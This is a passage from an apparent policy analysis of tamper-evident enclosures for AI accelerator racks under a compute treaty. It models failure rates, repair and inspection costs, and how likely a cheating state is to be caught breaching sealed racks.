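IBM's failure rate falls in a similar range. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures while running large models, cites IBM as reporting that 2–5% of its hardware fails each month and that many failures need repair by the vendor. If that rate is for servers with eight GPUs, and each failure involves one GPU, it comes to 3–7.5% a year per GPU.

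None of these figures comes from a large fleet of NVL72 racks, and newer accelerators such as the B200, which has 192 GB of memory, may do worse. *Leto* (2026), another paper on recovery, cites a production study in which H100s with 96 GB had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors as A100s with 40 GB.

### Failures that a restart can fix

These calculations are too pessimistic because they count every interruption as a dead accelerator. Often the accelerator works again after a restart, and nobody has to open the enclosure. *Leto* cites two measurements of how often restarting the training job on the same hardware was enough: 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. If the same shares applied to accelerator failures at the Llama 3 rate, a rack would have between 1.8 and 5 failures a year that needed more than a restart. Some of those would need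 only a hardware reset.

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 B200s in South Korea that had 17 failures in 55 days. The GPU driver identified ten of them, equivalent to 9 or 10 a year in a rack of 72 GPUs. But NVIDIA's recommended response to all ten was to restart the job, reset the GPU or reboot the server. Lablup does not say how many GPUs had to be replaced, which is the number an enclosure designer most needs.

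A sealed rack should let the operator reset each accelerator and switch each server off and on from outside. This would avoid many openings, though the verifier would have to check the controls as one more connection. Even a reboot can take a long time to organise. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault on an American supercomputer that needed only a reboot but kept a server out of use for 23 hours, because the operators first let its other jobs finish.

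Temporary failures also make it harder to interpret a missing "all OK" signal. Harack and colleagues point out that AI chips often need maintenance or fail permanently, so losing contact with one is not reliable evidence of tampering. At a site with 80 failures a day, the verifier couldn't send an inspector to check every accelerator that stopped signaling. It would need other evidence, such as the server's power draw at the time.

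### A few bad machines

The calculations also assume that failures are independent, but in practice a few machines cause a large share of the problems. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a large job. Some of these exclusions were precautions or responses to slow running, so not every exclusion means that a part had broken. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted data or numerical errors to seven machines.

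The operator of a sealed rack can therefore find many of the bad machines before closing the door. Reflection, an American AI company, tests every server for 2 to 2.5 hours before it enters service or returns from repair, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Before sealing a rack, an operator could run it at full load for several weeks, replace whatever failed and then invite the verifier to watch the closing. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that owning an accelerator in a GB200 NVL72 costs a large cloud company $1.86 per hour. At that rate, four weeks of testing would cost about $90,000 per rack if the rack did no useful work, and far less if it ran ordinary jobs during the trial.

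Some failures disable many accelerators at once, and no number of spares would fix them. Reflection reports several power events that made its entire fleet unusable. Patel and Nishball's *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025) lists downtime from the backplane, the shared wiring at the back of the rack, among the problems of early GB200 systems. Semiconductor Engineering's *Data Centers Need High Reliability Semiconductors* adds that these faults caused data errors that could take hours to isolate and fix. Someone would have to open a sealed rack to repair its backplane, even if all 72 accelerators were working.

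### Spares inside the enclosure

The simplest remedy is to put more accelerators in the enclosure than the work requires. Petrie and Aarne compare this to a solid-state drive, which has spare memory to replace regions that wear out. Recent NVIDIA accelerators also replace faulty rows of their own memory with spare ones.

Operators of NVL72 racks may already have the spares they need. According to Semiconductor Engineering, NVIDIA recommends running 64 of the 72 accelerators and keeping the other eight in reserve or on work that can be interrupted. Eight spares would have about a 96% chance of lasting two years at the lower Meta rate, but only a 79% chance of lasting one year at the Llama 3 rate. Eight idle accelerators cost about $130,000 a year at SemiAnalysis's price, but an operator who follows NVIDIA's advice pays this with or without an enclosure.

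This works only if the operator can switch off one accelerator and keep using the other three in its server. If a dead accelerator makes the whole server unusable, each failure removes four accelerators and the eight spares cover only two failures. The chance of lasting a year then falls to about 60% at the lower rate and 4% at the higher one. Faults in other parts can also stop a server from working. In Meta's newer data, PCIe devices, storage drives and system memory caused 154 of the 678 interruptions. If an NVL72 server had such faults as often as Meta's servers did, a rack would have another three or four a year. A designer could avoid some of these faults by leaving the drives out and loading software over the network.

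The treaty's count also has to include spare accelerators and those that the operator reports as dead. A site with 100,000 accelerators in 1,389 racks would hold about 11,000 spares, more than five times as many accelerators as DeepSeek used for V3. If 3.2% fail each year, there would be 3,200 dead accelerators after the first year, and a state could report a working one as dead to hide its use.

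Harack and colleagues suggest that a pod could prove that a dead chip is switched off, and that sensors could provide a second source of evidence. Measuring power is promising. If three supposedly dead B200s were running at full load, the rack would draw up to 3.6 kW more than its declared work could explain, or about 3% of its total. But the power used by ordinary work also varies, so the verifier would have to compare averages over hours or days.

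### Why some networks tolerate a dead accelerator better

Spares are useful only if the other accelerators can keep communicating when one fails. In an NVL72, they communicate through central switches. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes the GB300 version, in which each of the 72 GPUs has 18 NVLink ports, one for each of the rack's 18 switch chips. If a GPU fails, the other 71 keep their full bandwidth, because none of their traffic passed through it. If a switch chip fails, every GPU loses one of its 18 ports, or less than 6% of its bandwidth. A group of 64 GPUs needs only 16 of the switches, so the rack can work around a failed one without slowing down.

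Google connects its TPU accelerators in a grid, where each chip links directly only to its neighbours and passes on messages for chips farther away. Suppose eight chips form a ring and each adds its result to a running total before passing it on. If one chip dies, the software has to send the total back the other way or through another row. Petrie and Aarne expect a single dead device to cause significant routing problems in such a network. A sealed grid would therefore need more spare capacity than a sealed NVL72, or some way to rearrange its connections without opening the enclosure.

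Training software can make up for failures on a larger scale. In ordinary training, one failure stops every accelerator in the job. At about 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues found that failures came 18 minutes apart and recovery took up to 10 minutes, which left only 44% of the time for training. They divided the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs, each with its own copy of the model, so that one group could drop out and rejoin while the others continued. This raised the share of time spent training to 80%. With such software, an operator could take a group of sealed racks out of a training run for repair without stopping the rest.

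### When is it worth opening a rack?

Suppose the operator replaces all the dead accelerators each time it opens a rack, and the whole rack is out of service during the repair. Opening it often wastes time on repairs, but opening it rarely leaves more dead accelerators inside. The average share of capacity lost is roughly:

loss = D ÷ T + r × T ÷ 2

The loss is smallest when T = √(2D ÷ r), where T is the time between openings in years, D is the length of each outage in years and r is the yearly failure rate.

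The table applies this to four arrangements. The outage times are assumptions, since nobody has published measurements. A repair might take a day if the verifier's inspectors live near the site, a week if they have to travel, and two weeks if the rack has to go to a verification facility. The last column uses the lower failure rate and SemiAnalysis's ownership cost, which comes to $1.17 million a year per rack.

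| Arrangement | Capacity lost at 3.2% failures a year | Capacity lost at 9% failures a year | Annual cost per rack at the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors, 1 day per repair | 1.3% (open every 5 months) | 2.2% (every 3 months) | $16,000 |
| Travelling inspectors, 7 days | 3.5% (every 13 months) | 5.9% (every 8 months) | $41,000 |
| Return to a verification facility, 14 days | 5.0% (every 19 months) | 8.3% (every 11 months) | $58,000 |
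| Never opened in five years | 7.6% | 20% | $89,000 |

Only resident inspectors keep the loss close to the 1–2% that Petrie and Aarne guessed developers would normally tolerate. Even at the lower failure rate, a rack that nobody ever opens loses more than the 5% they guessed developers would tolerate in regulated cases, which counts against designs that depend on a permanent seal.

Spares that the operator would have bought anyway reduce these losses considerably. As long as no more than eight accelerators have failed, the operator loses only the outage time. A rack that goes to a verification facility for two weeks every two years then loses 1.9% of its capacity instead of 5%.

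### Repairs under supervision

Harack and colleagues propose that an inspector oversee any hardware work inside a pod, and say the effect on efficiency needs further study. In the fleet of 1,389 racks, opening each rack every five months means about nine openings a day. Suppose each opening takes two inspectors a full day, and each inspector costs $250,000 a year and works 220 days. Each opening would then cost about $2,300 in inspectors' time, or $7.6 million a year across the fleet. Over five years, that is about 0.7% of the fleet's purchase price, at $4 million a rack.

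Besides watching the repair, the inspectors would need to check the replacement parts, which have spent months outside the enclosure in the prover's possession. The prover could offer several replacement servers and let the inspectors choose which to install and which to take away for dismantling. The inspectors would also keep the failed parts and confirm that the sensors work after the door closes. An enclosure that opens twice a year should have a proper door with its own sensors, so that a mesh or PUF cover doesn't have to be replaced at every repair.

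Inspectors cannot visit a container whose location is secret, so the prover would have to bring it back to the facility where both sides first examined it. Harack and colleagues expect moderate costs from downtime, transport and reinspection. To reduce the number of trips, they suggest planning for a certain rate of failures, either by adding spare capacity or by letting performance decline gradually. A rival's satellites could also track the container back to its secret location after each trip, which is another reason to include more spares than an ordinary rack would have.

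Sealing each server separately would let operators keep replacing failed servers quickly, as they do now. A technician would swap the sealed server for another from a stock the verifier had already approved, while the rest of the rack kept running. The failed server would go to a facility for supervised repair. Each failure would take three healthy accelerators out of use along with the dead one. If 3,200 servers a year each spent a month in repair, about 1,070 accelerators would be away at any time, or 1.1% of the fleet. That is slightly better than sealed racks with resident inspectors, but NVLink connections would then cross the enclosure boundary.

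### Leaving the pumps and power supplies outside

Technicians can repair parts outside the boundary without an inspector. Pumps and power supplies are good candidates for placement there because they wear out and do not handle secret data. Reflection attributes most of its sudden server crashes to power faults, which its data-centre provider promptly fixed. The provider could not have fixed them so quickly if the faulty equipment had been inside a sealed rack.

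For existing racks, though, it may be better to keep the power supplies inside the enclosure, so that the cables through its wall stay thin, and to install extra ones in case one fails. Kyber's higher voltage would make it easier to move the power supplies outside, since 120 kW at 800 volts takes only 150 amps.

All the pumps can be outside if the building's coolant flows straight through the enclosure. A closed loop is more secure but needs pumps inside. With two pumps that can each carry the full flow, the rack could keep running after one fails until the next scheduled opening.

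### What the enclosure costs

MIRI has published the only detailed estimate of material costs. It estimates that the parts for its metal room around eight racks would cost about $35,000 to $150,000, assuming mass production for AI clusters worldwide. At an assumed price of $4 million a rack, this is 0.1–0.5% of the cost of the hardware inside, or about $60 to $260 per accelerator.

The price of a rack makes little difference to this result. Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) says the often-quoted $3 million price was for the GB200 version, not the newer GB300. At $3 million, MIRI's parts would still cost no more than about 0.6% of the rack's price.

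The walls are cheap. MIRI calculates that 68 square metres of one-millimetre sheet steel would cost $310 to $445 before cutting and assembly. The power filters are probably the largest expense and the hardest to price, because manufacturers currently make most of them to order by hand. MIRI got its lower figure by doubling the cost of a filter's main components to allow for assembly and testing. The true cost could be well above that if mass production is slow to start.

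The estimate leaves out guards and inspections, which MIRI expects to cost more than the enclosure. Each site needs its own guards. Suppose the verifier needs five people to staff one post around the clock, at $100,000 a year each. That comes to $2.5 million over five years, which is less than 0.05% of the price of 1,389 racks but more than 6% of the price of ten. A treaty that required guards at every small data centre would be expensive, and states would have good reason to concentrate their accelerators at a few large sites.

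Destroying hardware to look for hidden devices can cost more than the enclosures. MIRI notes that dismantling a sample of ten racks would ruin tens of millions of dollars of equipment each time. The parts to enclose all 1,389 racks in the fleet would cost $6 million to $26 million, while dismantling one sample would cost $40 million. If the prover had altered 5% of the racks, the sample would have only a 40% chance of including an altered one.

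Sampling individual servers would be better. An NVL72 server costs roughly $220,000, including its share of the rest of the rack, so 58 of them cost about $13 million. If the prover had altered 5% of the servers, this sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered server. MIRI also suggests dismantling only the parts that are cheap to replace or especially good hiding places, which would reduce the cost further.

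These figures add up to a rough five-year total for the fleet, with resident inspectors and one sample of 58 servers a year. The lower figures are based on an annual failure rate of 3.2%, and the higher ones on 9%. The total counts 1% of capacity as worth 1% of the purchase price.

| Item | Share of the fleet's price |
|---|---|
| Parts for MIRI's enclosure | 0.1–0.5% |
| Capacity lost to failures and repairs | 1.3–2.2% |
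| Inspectors at each opening | 0.7–1.2% |
| Servers destroyed in inspections | 1.2% |
| Total | 3.3–5.1% |

Petrie and Aarne guess that this cost is more than developers would normally tolerate, but about what they might accept under regulation. It is far below the 20% that Petrie and Aarne think is possible with high-level support, which a treaty between rival governments would presumably have. False alarms could change this conclusion, because enclosures that destroyed accelerators in error might double the cost.

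### The missing price of tamper response

Nobody seems to have published a price for a rack enclosure with a mesh, a battery and a way to disable the accelerators, all of which MIRI's design leaves out. The tolerable overhead of one per cent on a $4 million rack gives a designer a budget of $40,000, or about $4,400 for each of the nine square metres of surface, including sensors, electronics and assembly. The electronics could take up a small part of that. If a rack needed 480 panels the size of Immler and colleagues' cover, and each had a pulse circuit like the one Götte and Scheuermann built for less than €10, the circuits would cost under €5,000.

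The main uncertainty is probably the cost of development, testing and certification, which is about the same for a hundred racks as for ten thousand. If that cost were a hypothetical $50 million, it would add $36,000 per rack across the fleet of 1,389, or 0.9% of a rack's price. With ten times as many racks, the share would fall below 0.1%.

### Compared with redesigning the chip

Petrie and Aarne estimate how long changes to the accelerator itself would take, but not what they would cost. NVIDIA and its suppliers would know the cost of adding security circuits, but have not published it. The cost per chip could be very small because the manufacturer pays for the design once and uses it in many chips. If a redesign cost a hypothetical $500 million and the manufacturer sold five million accelerators, it would add $100 to each. That is about 0.2% of each accelerator's share of the price of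 a $4 million rack, which is roughly $55,000.

Running costs may matter more. By Petrie and Aarne's figures, encryption at the chip's boundary uses about 4% of an H100's computing power, while encryption at the rack's boundary uses at most 0.5%. The difference is worth about $140,000 per rack, several times the cost of a tamper-responding wall budgeted at 1% of the rack's price. However, buyers of Vera Rubin racks pay for NVLink encryption anyway.

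On-chip protection would also save most of the cost of supervised repairs, because technicians could replace a server without exposing the others. In the fleet example, repairs and the inspectors who watch them account for 2–3.4% of the price, far more than the enclosure's parts. On-chip protection would therefore probably be cheaper for a state that could wait for new accelerators. A state that wanted to bring its existing racks under a treaty would have to buy enclosures or replace the racks at $4 million each.

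## How much harder does an enclosure make a state's attack?

A verifier cares less about what the enclosures cost than about what a cheating state would have to spend and risk to get past them. A simple model separates the money from the risk. The money is:

total cost = fixed cost of developing the attack + number of enclosures breached × cost per breach

The fixed cost pays for the laboratory, the specialists and the units they ruin while learning. The cost per breach pays for opening one more enclosure and, if the state wants to keep the attack secret, for making it look untouched afterwards. The risk is:

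chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − d)^(number of breaches)

Here d is the chance that the verifier notices any single breach, through an alarm, a camera, an inspector or a spy. If d is 1%, one breach stays secret 99% of the time, but a hundred breaches all stay secret only 37% of the time. The formula assumes that each breach has an independent chance of being noticed, which is wrong if the state has a reusable way to defeat the enclosure.

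Suppose a state wants to free 10,000 accelerators from monitoring, a tenth of the 100,000 in the earlier examples. If each accelerator has its own enclosure and d is 1%, the state has to breach 10,000 enclosures and discovery is practically certain. If the accelerators are in sealed racks of 72, the state has to breach only 139:

1 − 0.99^139 ≈ 0.75

The state now has a one in four chance of going undetected, although each enclosure is as hard to open secretly as before.

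| Enclosure around | Breaches needed for 10,000 accelerators | Chance of discovery if d = 1% | d needed for a 99% chance of discovery | d needed to match separate enclosures with d = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accelerator | 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Server of 8 | 1,250 | Over 99.99% | 0.4% | 8% |
| Rack of 72 | 139 | 75% | 3.3% | 52% |
| Pod of 576 | 18 | 17% | 23% | 99.7% |

The rack's value in the last column is 1 − 0.99^72 ≈ 0.515. Secretly opening one rack would have to be about as risky as opening 72 separate enclosures, so the verifier would have to notice about 52% of rack breaches.

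A larger enclosure therefore has to be much stronger, and much more expensive to breach, to give the same protection. If breaching a single accelerator's enclosure costs a hypothetical $50,000, breaching a rack's enclosure would have to cost $3.6 million, nearly the price of the rack, to be equally discouraging.

### How strong does a rack have to be?

A rack enclosure with a d of 52% protects as well as 72 separate enclosures against violations of every size. A verifier who worries only about large violations can accept a lower d. With a d of 3.3%, the verifier has a 99% chance of catching a state that opens 139 racks. But a state that wants only as many accelerators as DeepSeek used for V3 needs to open just 29 racks, and the chance of catching it is 62%. With a d of 1%, the chance of catching that smaller violation is 25%.

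Treaty partners can sometimes deter a covert state without being almost certain to catch it. If the chance of discovery is 75%, the penalty for being caught has to be at least a third larger than the gain. If the chance is 25%, the penalty has to be about four times the gain, which is much harder to threaten credibly.

Could a rack reach 52%? It might, if several imperfect defences work independently. Suppose the enclosure's own sensors notice 30% of breaches, cameras in the hall notice 20% and later inspections find 15%. Together they notice:

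1 − 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.85 ≈ 0.52

Even the worst result for the cheap radios in Staat and colleagues' needle tests, 77%, would be good enough. But that figure excludes the areas with the weakest signal. An attacker chooses where to drill, so a rack's d is its value at the weakest point on the surface, not the average over the whole surface.

Wrapping 72 accelerator boards separately takes up to about 7 square metres of protected surface, and wrapping the whole rack takes about 9, so the same total budget buys walls of roughly the same quality either way. The higher cost of a rack's enclosure therefore doesn't automatically make it stronger. A rack enclosure does have room for more kinds of sensor, and it leaves far fewer objects for cameras and guards to watch.

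Fewer breaches also require fewer people. Suppose a team of four needs a week to open an enclosure, do its work and hide the traces. To breach 10,000 enclosures in a year of 50 working weeks, the state would need 200 teams, or 800 people. For 139 racks it would need three teams, or 12 people, plus whoever altered the accelerators inside. Petrie and Aarne point out that dozens of employees took part in Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which the company altered cars to pass tests. That secret was probably harder to keep than one shared by 12 government specialists would be, and much easier to keep than one shared by 800.

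### One method for every rack

The model's two costs change very differently as an attack grows. The table compares two hypothetical attacks on 10,000 accelerators. The laborious one is fairly cheap to develop but takes a lot of work each time. The reusable break costs more to develop but takes much less work each time.

| Attack | Fixed cost | Cost per breach | Total with separate enclosures | Total with sealed racks |
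|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laborious | $10 million | $50,000 | $510 million | $17 million |
| Reusable | $100 million | $500 | $105 million | $100 million |

Enclosing servers separately, rather than by the rack, makes the laborious attack 30 times more expensive but the reusable break only 5% more expensive. How much protection a verifier loses by enclosing whole racks therefore depends on which kind of attack the state can find.

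Strengthening enclosures is also useful only up to a point. A state that could secretly buy 139 racks elsewhere at the normal price would pay $556 million, so it would have little reason to spend much more than that on breaking enclosures. The laborious attack on separate enclosures already costs nearly that much. Beyond that point, the verifier would do better to spend money looking for undeclared data centres than making enclosures stronger.

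A reusable break also makes the discovery formula unreliable. If the method leaves no traces, inspectors will miss the breach of the 139th rack as well as the first. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the state has found such a method, and that d is 1% otherwise. The chance of discovering at least one breach is then 38% for 139 breaches and 50% for 10,000, and adding more enclosures can never raise it above 50%.

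Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but think it would probably be difficult to do this to a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without detection. This argument is reasonable if defeating each seal takes careful handwork and the attacker sometimes makes mistakes, but it is much weaker if the attacker has a method that succeeds every time. It is also weaker when one seal protects 72 accelerators, because the attacker has fewer seals to defeat and so fewer chances to make a mistake.

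A verifier might respond by using several enclosure designs across the site. If three suppliers each protected a third of the 1,389 racks, a state that could defeat one design could still open 463 racks. Those hold about 33,000 accelerators, more than three times as many as the state in the example wanted. Mixing designs therefore limits a state that needs nearly all of the site's accelerators, but does little against one that needs a tenth of them. Stopping a smaller violation requires different defences on the same rack.

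Breaching one enclosure can also expose traffic from devices outside it. In the encrypted network that Petrie and Aarne describe, each device uses a single key for the data it sends to all of its partners, so a state that compromised one device could use the keys stored there to read its partners' data or forge messages that appeared to come from them. They suggest that senders occasionally sign their past traffic with a separate private key, which would make forgery harder. Without such precautions, a state may need fewer breaches than the total number of accelerators divided by the number in each enclosure.

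### Two barriers around the same chip

Rack enclosures and protection on the chip can work together. If the state has to alter the accelerators themselves, it must first get through the rack's wall and then defeat each chip's own defences, using delicate equipment in whatever space it has managed to open. The two costs add up:

total cost = both fixed costs + 139 × cost per rack + 10,000 × cost per chip

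The chance of staying undiscovered is the chance that nobody notices any of the rack breaches, multiplied by the chance that nobody notices any of the chip alterations. In the example, the rack breaches stay secret about 25% of the time. Suppose the verifier has only a one in 10,000 chance of noticing each altered chip. The state escapes notice on all 10,000 chips about 37% of the time, and on both layers:

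0.25 × 0.37 ≈ 0.09

Adding the chips' own defences to the rack enclosure raises the chance of discovery from 75% to 91%, even though each chip's defences are almost useless on their own. The enclosure leaves fewer ways to reach the chips, but it also reduces the number of separate times the attacker risks discovery. The chips' defences raise that number again because the attacker must take a separate risk with each chip.

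Layers also help against methods that leave no trace. If the state has a 50% chance of finding such a method for each of two barriers, and the two chances are independent, it has a 25% chance of finding both. In practice, success with one would probably make success with the other more likely, because the same laboratory would work on both. This effect would be strongest if one company supplied both barriers, or if the state had a spy in the organisation that designed them. Barriers supplied by two rival blocs would be more independent, although the prover would still know the secrets of the one its own bloc supplied.

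All this assumes that the attack has to pass through both barriers. A state may not need to touch the accelerators if it can alter the guarantee processor or the sensors that supply its readings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that a single guarantee processor in an enclosure is easier to harden physically than thousands of security blocks scattered across a chip, but is also a single point of failure. The state would have to defeat 139 guarantee processors if each rack had one, or 10,000 if each accelerator had its own.

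Harack and colleagues would add more streams of evidence, such as power readings and data from sound or vibration sensors on key components. Each stream could have its own root of trust, so a state that altered one would also have to falsify the others consistently. They also suggest that the verifier send cryptographic challenges to the hardware. If every important part had to answer every few seconds, the state would have very little time to disconnect and modify anything. This works only if nobody has copied the keys that sign the answers, and Harack and colleagues think it might require supervising the supply chain and having inspectors present at installation.

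Ordinary security has to stop every attack, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. MIRI argues that a treaty reverses this, because a covert state loses if the verifier catches it even once. A new layer is therefore useful even if it would usually fail, but only while the verifier can tell a real breach from a fault. If the verifier dismissed half of the genuine warnings as sensor faults, the chance of discovering each breach (d) would fall from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance of discovering at least one of 139 rack breaches would fall from 75% to 50%.

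### What a sample of racks can find

Inspectors can look for altered racks even if no alarm has sounded. MIRI gives a formula with the same structure as the discovery model:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here p is the share of racks that the state has altered and n is the number that inspectors check, chosen at random. If the state has altered 10% of the racks and inspectors check ten:

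1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

The 139 racks in the example are 10% of the fleet of 1,389, so one visit of this kind would have a 65% chance of finding the cheating. Checking 29 racks would raise the chance to 95%. Three visits with a fresh sample of ten each time would do the same, if the altered racks stayed altered.

A smaller violation is much harder to find. The 29 racks that hold enough accelerators for DeepSeek's V3 are 2% of the fleet. Inspectors who sampled ten racks would have a 19% chance of finding one of them, and they would have to check roughly 140 to have a 95% chance.

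Inspectors could achieve a d of 1% by thoroughly checking 14 of the 1,389 racks. Each altered rack would then have a 1% chance of being in the sample, even if it had no working sensors. If each accelerator had its own enclosure, inspectors would have to check 1,000 accelerators to give each the same chance.

Comparing enclosures at the same d therefore somewhat overstates the rack's disadvantage. If inspectors can manage only 14 checks and the state has altered 10% of the hardware, they have a 77% chance of finding an alteration whether they check 14 racks or 14 separately enclosed accelerators. The large enclosure's disadvantage comes mainly from alarms and human mistakes, because each breach is another chance for an alarm to go off or for someone to make a mistake. For random inspections, the main difference is how quickly each kind of enclosure can be checked. A rack has more surface,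 but an inspector can walk around it while it runs. Examining an enclosure around one accelerator requires taking the server out.

MIRI's formula assumes that inspectors recognise every altered rack they examine. If they recognise only half, their chance of finding at least one falls from 65% to 40%. MIRI expects that inspectors could give most of a data centre's pods a superficial check, such as measuring how much signal leaks through the walls. Many superficial checks can be more likely to find an alteration than a few thorough ones. If inspectors looked briefly at all 1,389 racks and had a 2% chance of recognising each of the 139 altered ones, they would have a 94% chance of finding at least one.

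But the 94% figure again assumes that the inspections' chances of catching a repair are independent. A brief check that misses a well-hidden repair on one rack will probably miss it on all of them, and checking a fresh sample next year will not help. A sensible programme would include brief checks of every rack, to catch careless work, and a few laboratory examinations, to catch methods that inspectors don't know about.

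Random inspection strongly constrains a cheater who must modify a broad array of hardware. But if one modified device is enough to compromise a larger system, for instance by giving someone access to all the unencrypted data inside a pod, Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to guard against this by inspecting finished hardware. A random sample of ten racks out of 1,389 would include one particular rack only 0.7% of the time. Sampling therefore offers a model's owner little protection against theft. It is more useful against a secret training run, unless one or two enclosures hold enough accelerators for the run.

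### How the IBM 4758 failed

Nobody has published a measured value of d or the cost per breach for an AI rack. The best public evidence about strong enclosures is still the track record of IBM's coprocessors, especially the 4758, which Anderson's team at Cambridge broke only by attacking its software.

The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, a Q&A from November 2001, explains that the break affected only cards running the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), a banking program that IBM supplied free with the card. It describes a physical attack on the card as "Hard".

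Their attack also fell outside the card's Level 4 certificate, which covered only the hardware and firmware. The operating system had a Level 3 validation, and the CCA had none. A bank that bought the card for its certificate was therefore relying on a program the certificate did not cover.

The attack needed someone with the right privileges, and the researchers estimated that perhaps three or four people in a bank had them. Under a treaty, the people with those privileges might all work for the prover. The researchers also expected the theft of the keys to leave no evidence. Inspecting the card's enclosure would reveal nothing, because nobody had opened it. Against a software attack like this, the enclosure adds nothing to d, however many devices the state compromises.

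IBM eventually fixed the flaw. In a message to a security mailing list, IBM employee Arnold (2002) reported that the Cambridge researchers were satisfied with the fix and that nobody had reported an attack on a 4758 by this method. The researchers had told IBM about this type of attack almost a year before they published it, so the fix took over a year, several times as long as DeepSeek-V3's training run.

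The same family of software had another serious flaw this year. Lutra Security's *IBM Common Cryptographic Architecture Arbitrary Command Execution* (2026) reports that two versions of the CCA could let a user who had not logged in run any command with elevated privileges. The entry, published in February, rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10 and classes it as exploitable over a network. An advisory from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, lists corrected versions for IBM's 4769 and 4770 coprocessors (*Critical Vulnerability in IBM Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA)*). The 4769's hardware had also passed at Level 4 (NIST, *Certificate #4079*).

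*Tamper Resistance* describes similar trouble with another company's security module. In 2019, two researchers found a software flaw in it, installed their own firmware and could download all of its secrets. Anderson writes that the attacks seen on high-end modules have exploited logical rather than physical flaws.

This is good evidence that a carefully designed enclosure can withstand a capable university team. It is much weaker evidence that one can withstand a state, since states have larger laboratories and no reason to publish a success. It may also reflect where attackers looked, since an attacker who can get the keys through the software inside doesn't need to drill through the enclosure.

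The record strongly supports keeping the software inside an AI rack's enclosure small. A flexHEG guarantee processor would have to check many kinds of rule, accept updates and communicate with thousands of others, which gives an attacker many places to look for flaws. Petrie and Aarne expect that a state which found a flaw in this logic could develop a way to exploit it across its whole fleet. An enclosure that only guards a key and sends "all OK" has much less software that could contain flaws.

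A software flaw is easier to repair than a weak enclosure wall. The verifier can require a corrected version and use attestation to check that the prover has installed it, provided nobody has already stolen the attestation keys. But a state that has left the treaty will refuse the update.

### How capable is the attacker?

Petrie and Aarne judge that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. In terms of the model, this means that the fixed cost is within a state's reach, but the cost per breach is unknown. The cost per breach determines whether a state could only demonstrate the attack on one rack or could use it to free 10,000 accelerators. They say this cost depends on how often each modification succeeds, how much equipment is available, and how much time and money each modification takes.

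A high fixed cost discourages a small violation more than a large one, because a large one spreads the cost over more accelerators. As a benchmark for that cost, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* plans for operations comparable to 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Spread over 10,000 accelerators, $1 billion is $100,000 each, nearly twice an accelerator's share of the price of a rack. Spread over 100,000, it is $10,000 each.

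The standard takes the term SL5 (Security Level 5) from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to Harack and colleagues, RAND found that few institutions, if any, can realistically defend against sustained attacks by the most capable institutions in the world. In 2025, they added that no civilian AI data centre was believed to be able to withstand a serious attack by a competent cyber state, and that reaching that level of security would take years of intense effort.

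Later work describes what such a defence would require, but does not show that anyone has it. The SL5 draft of March 2026 describes a facility that "could plausibly thwart" such operations, and its task force wants AI companies to have this option by 2028 or 2029. The draft lists unsolved problems, including whether private companies can vet their staff well enough.

These judgements apply only partly to a treaty. The guards, locked doors and staff vetting that SL5 depends on may all be under the prover's control. On the other hand, a covert treaty violator has to go unnoticed on every rack for as long as the treaty lasts, whereas a thief who copies a model succeeds even if the owner notices the next day.

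The defenders plan to put in far less effort than this attacker could. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to data-centre accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years. A thousand specialists working for four years would put 4,000 person-years into the attack. These figures overstate the imbalance, because the defenders can build on decades of commercial work, and Petrie and Aarne allow for more effort if promising ideas appear. They estimate that the whole flexHEG programme would cost $10 million to $100 million. They also suggest that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better able to judge whether an enclosure could resist an openly hostile state.

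The cost of an attack also changes over time. In the 2001 edition of his textbook, Anderson knew of no technology that could keep a skilled and determined attacker out of a smartcard. By the second edition, an attacker could be delayed by a year, have to spend more than $1 million, and still fail. In *Tamper Resistance*, from the 2020 edition, Anderson thinks attackers are catching up again and suspects that the cost of cloning a card will fall to tens of thousands of dollars, perhaps to thousands. These amounts do not apply to a rack, because a smartcard is a single cheap chip with no enclosure. But an enclosure that would cost $1 million to breach in 2027 may cost far less to breach in 2032, while the accelerators inside are still useful.

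Designers also cannot test against attacks that nobody has invented. In 2001, Anderson advised on a chip with defences against every attack its designers knew about. Within about a decade, a colleague had used a new technique to read its secret keys, with a detector sold to amateur astronomers. An operator can at least replace or strengthen a rack enclosure without replacing the accelerators. The verifier could plan for a new design every few years, which would force the state to pay the fixed cost again.

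Prizes could help measure that fixed cost before a treaty depends on it. Harack and colleagues suggest publishing the design of verification mechanisms and paying large prizes to anyone who finds an important flaw. They think this open testing could be more thorough than even the great powers could manage alone. If a $10 million prize for opening a rack unnoticed went unclaimed for two years, the verifier would have some evidence that the attack is expensive. The verifier would still not know whether a state had already succeeded, because a state that planned to use the method would have no reason to claim the prize.

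Petrie and Aarne cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent for making cheating harder without perfect verification. The example is discouraging because the convention has no inspection system of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining.

### A state that no longer hides

If a state has decided to leave the treaty openly, the threat depends on how many accelerators it can free and how quickly, and the discovery formula no longer matters.

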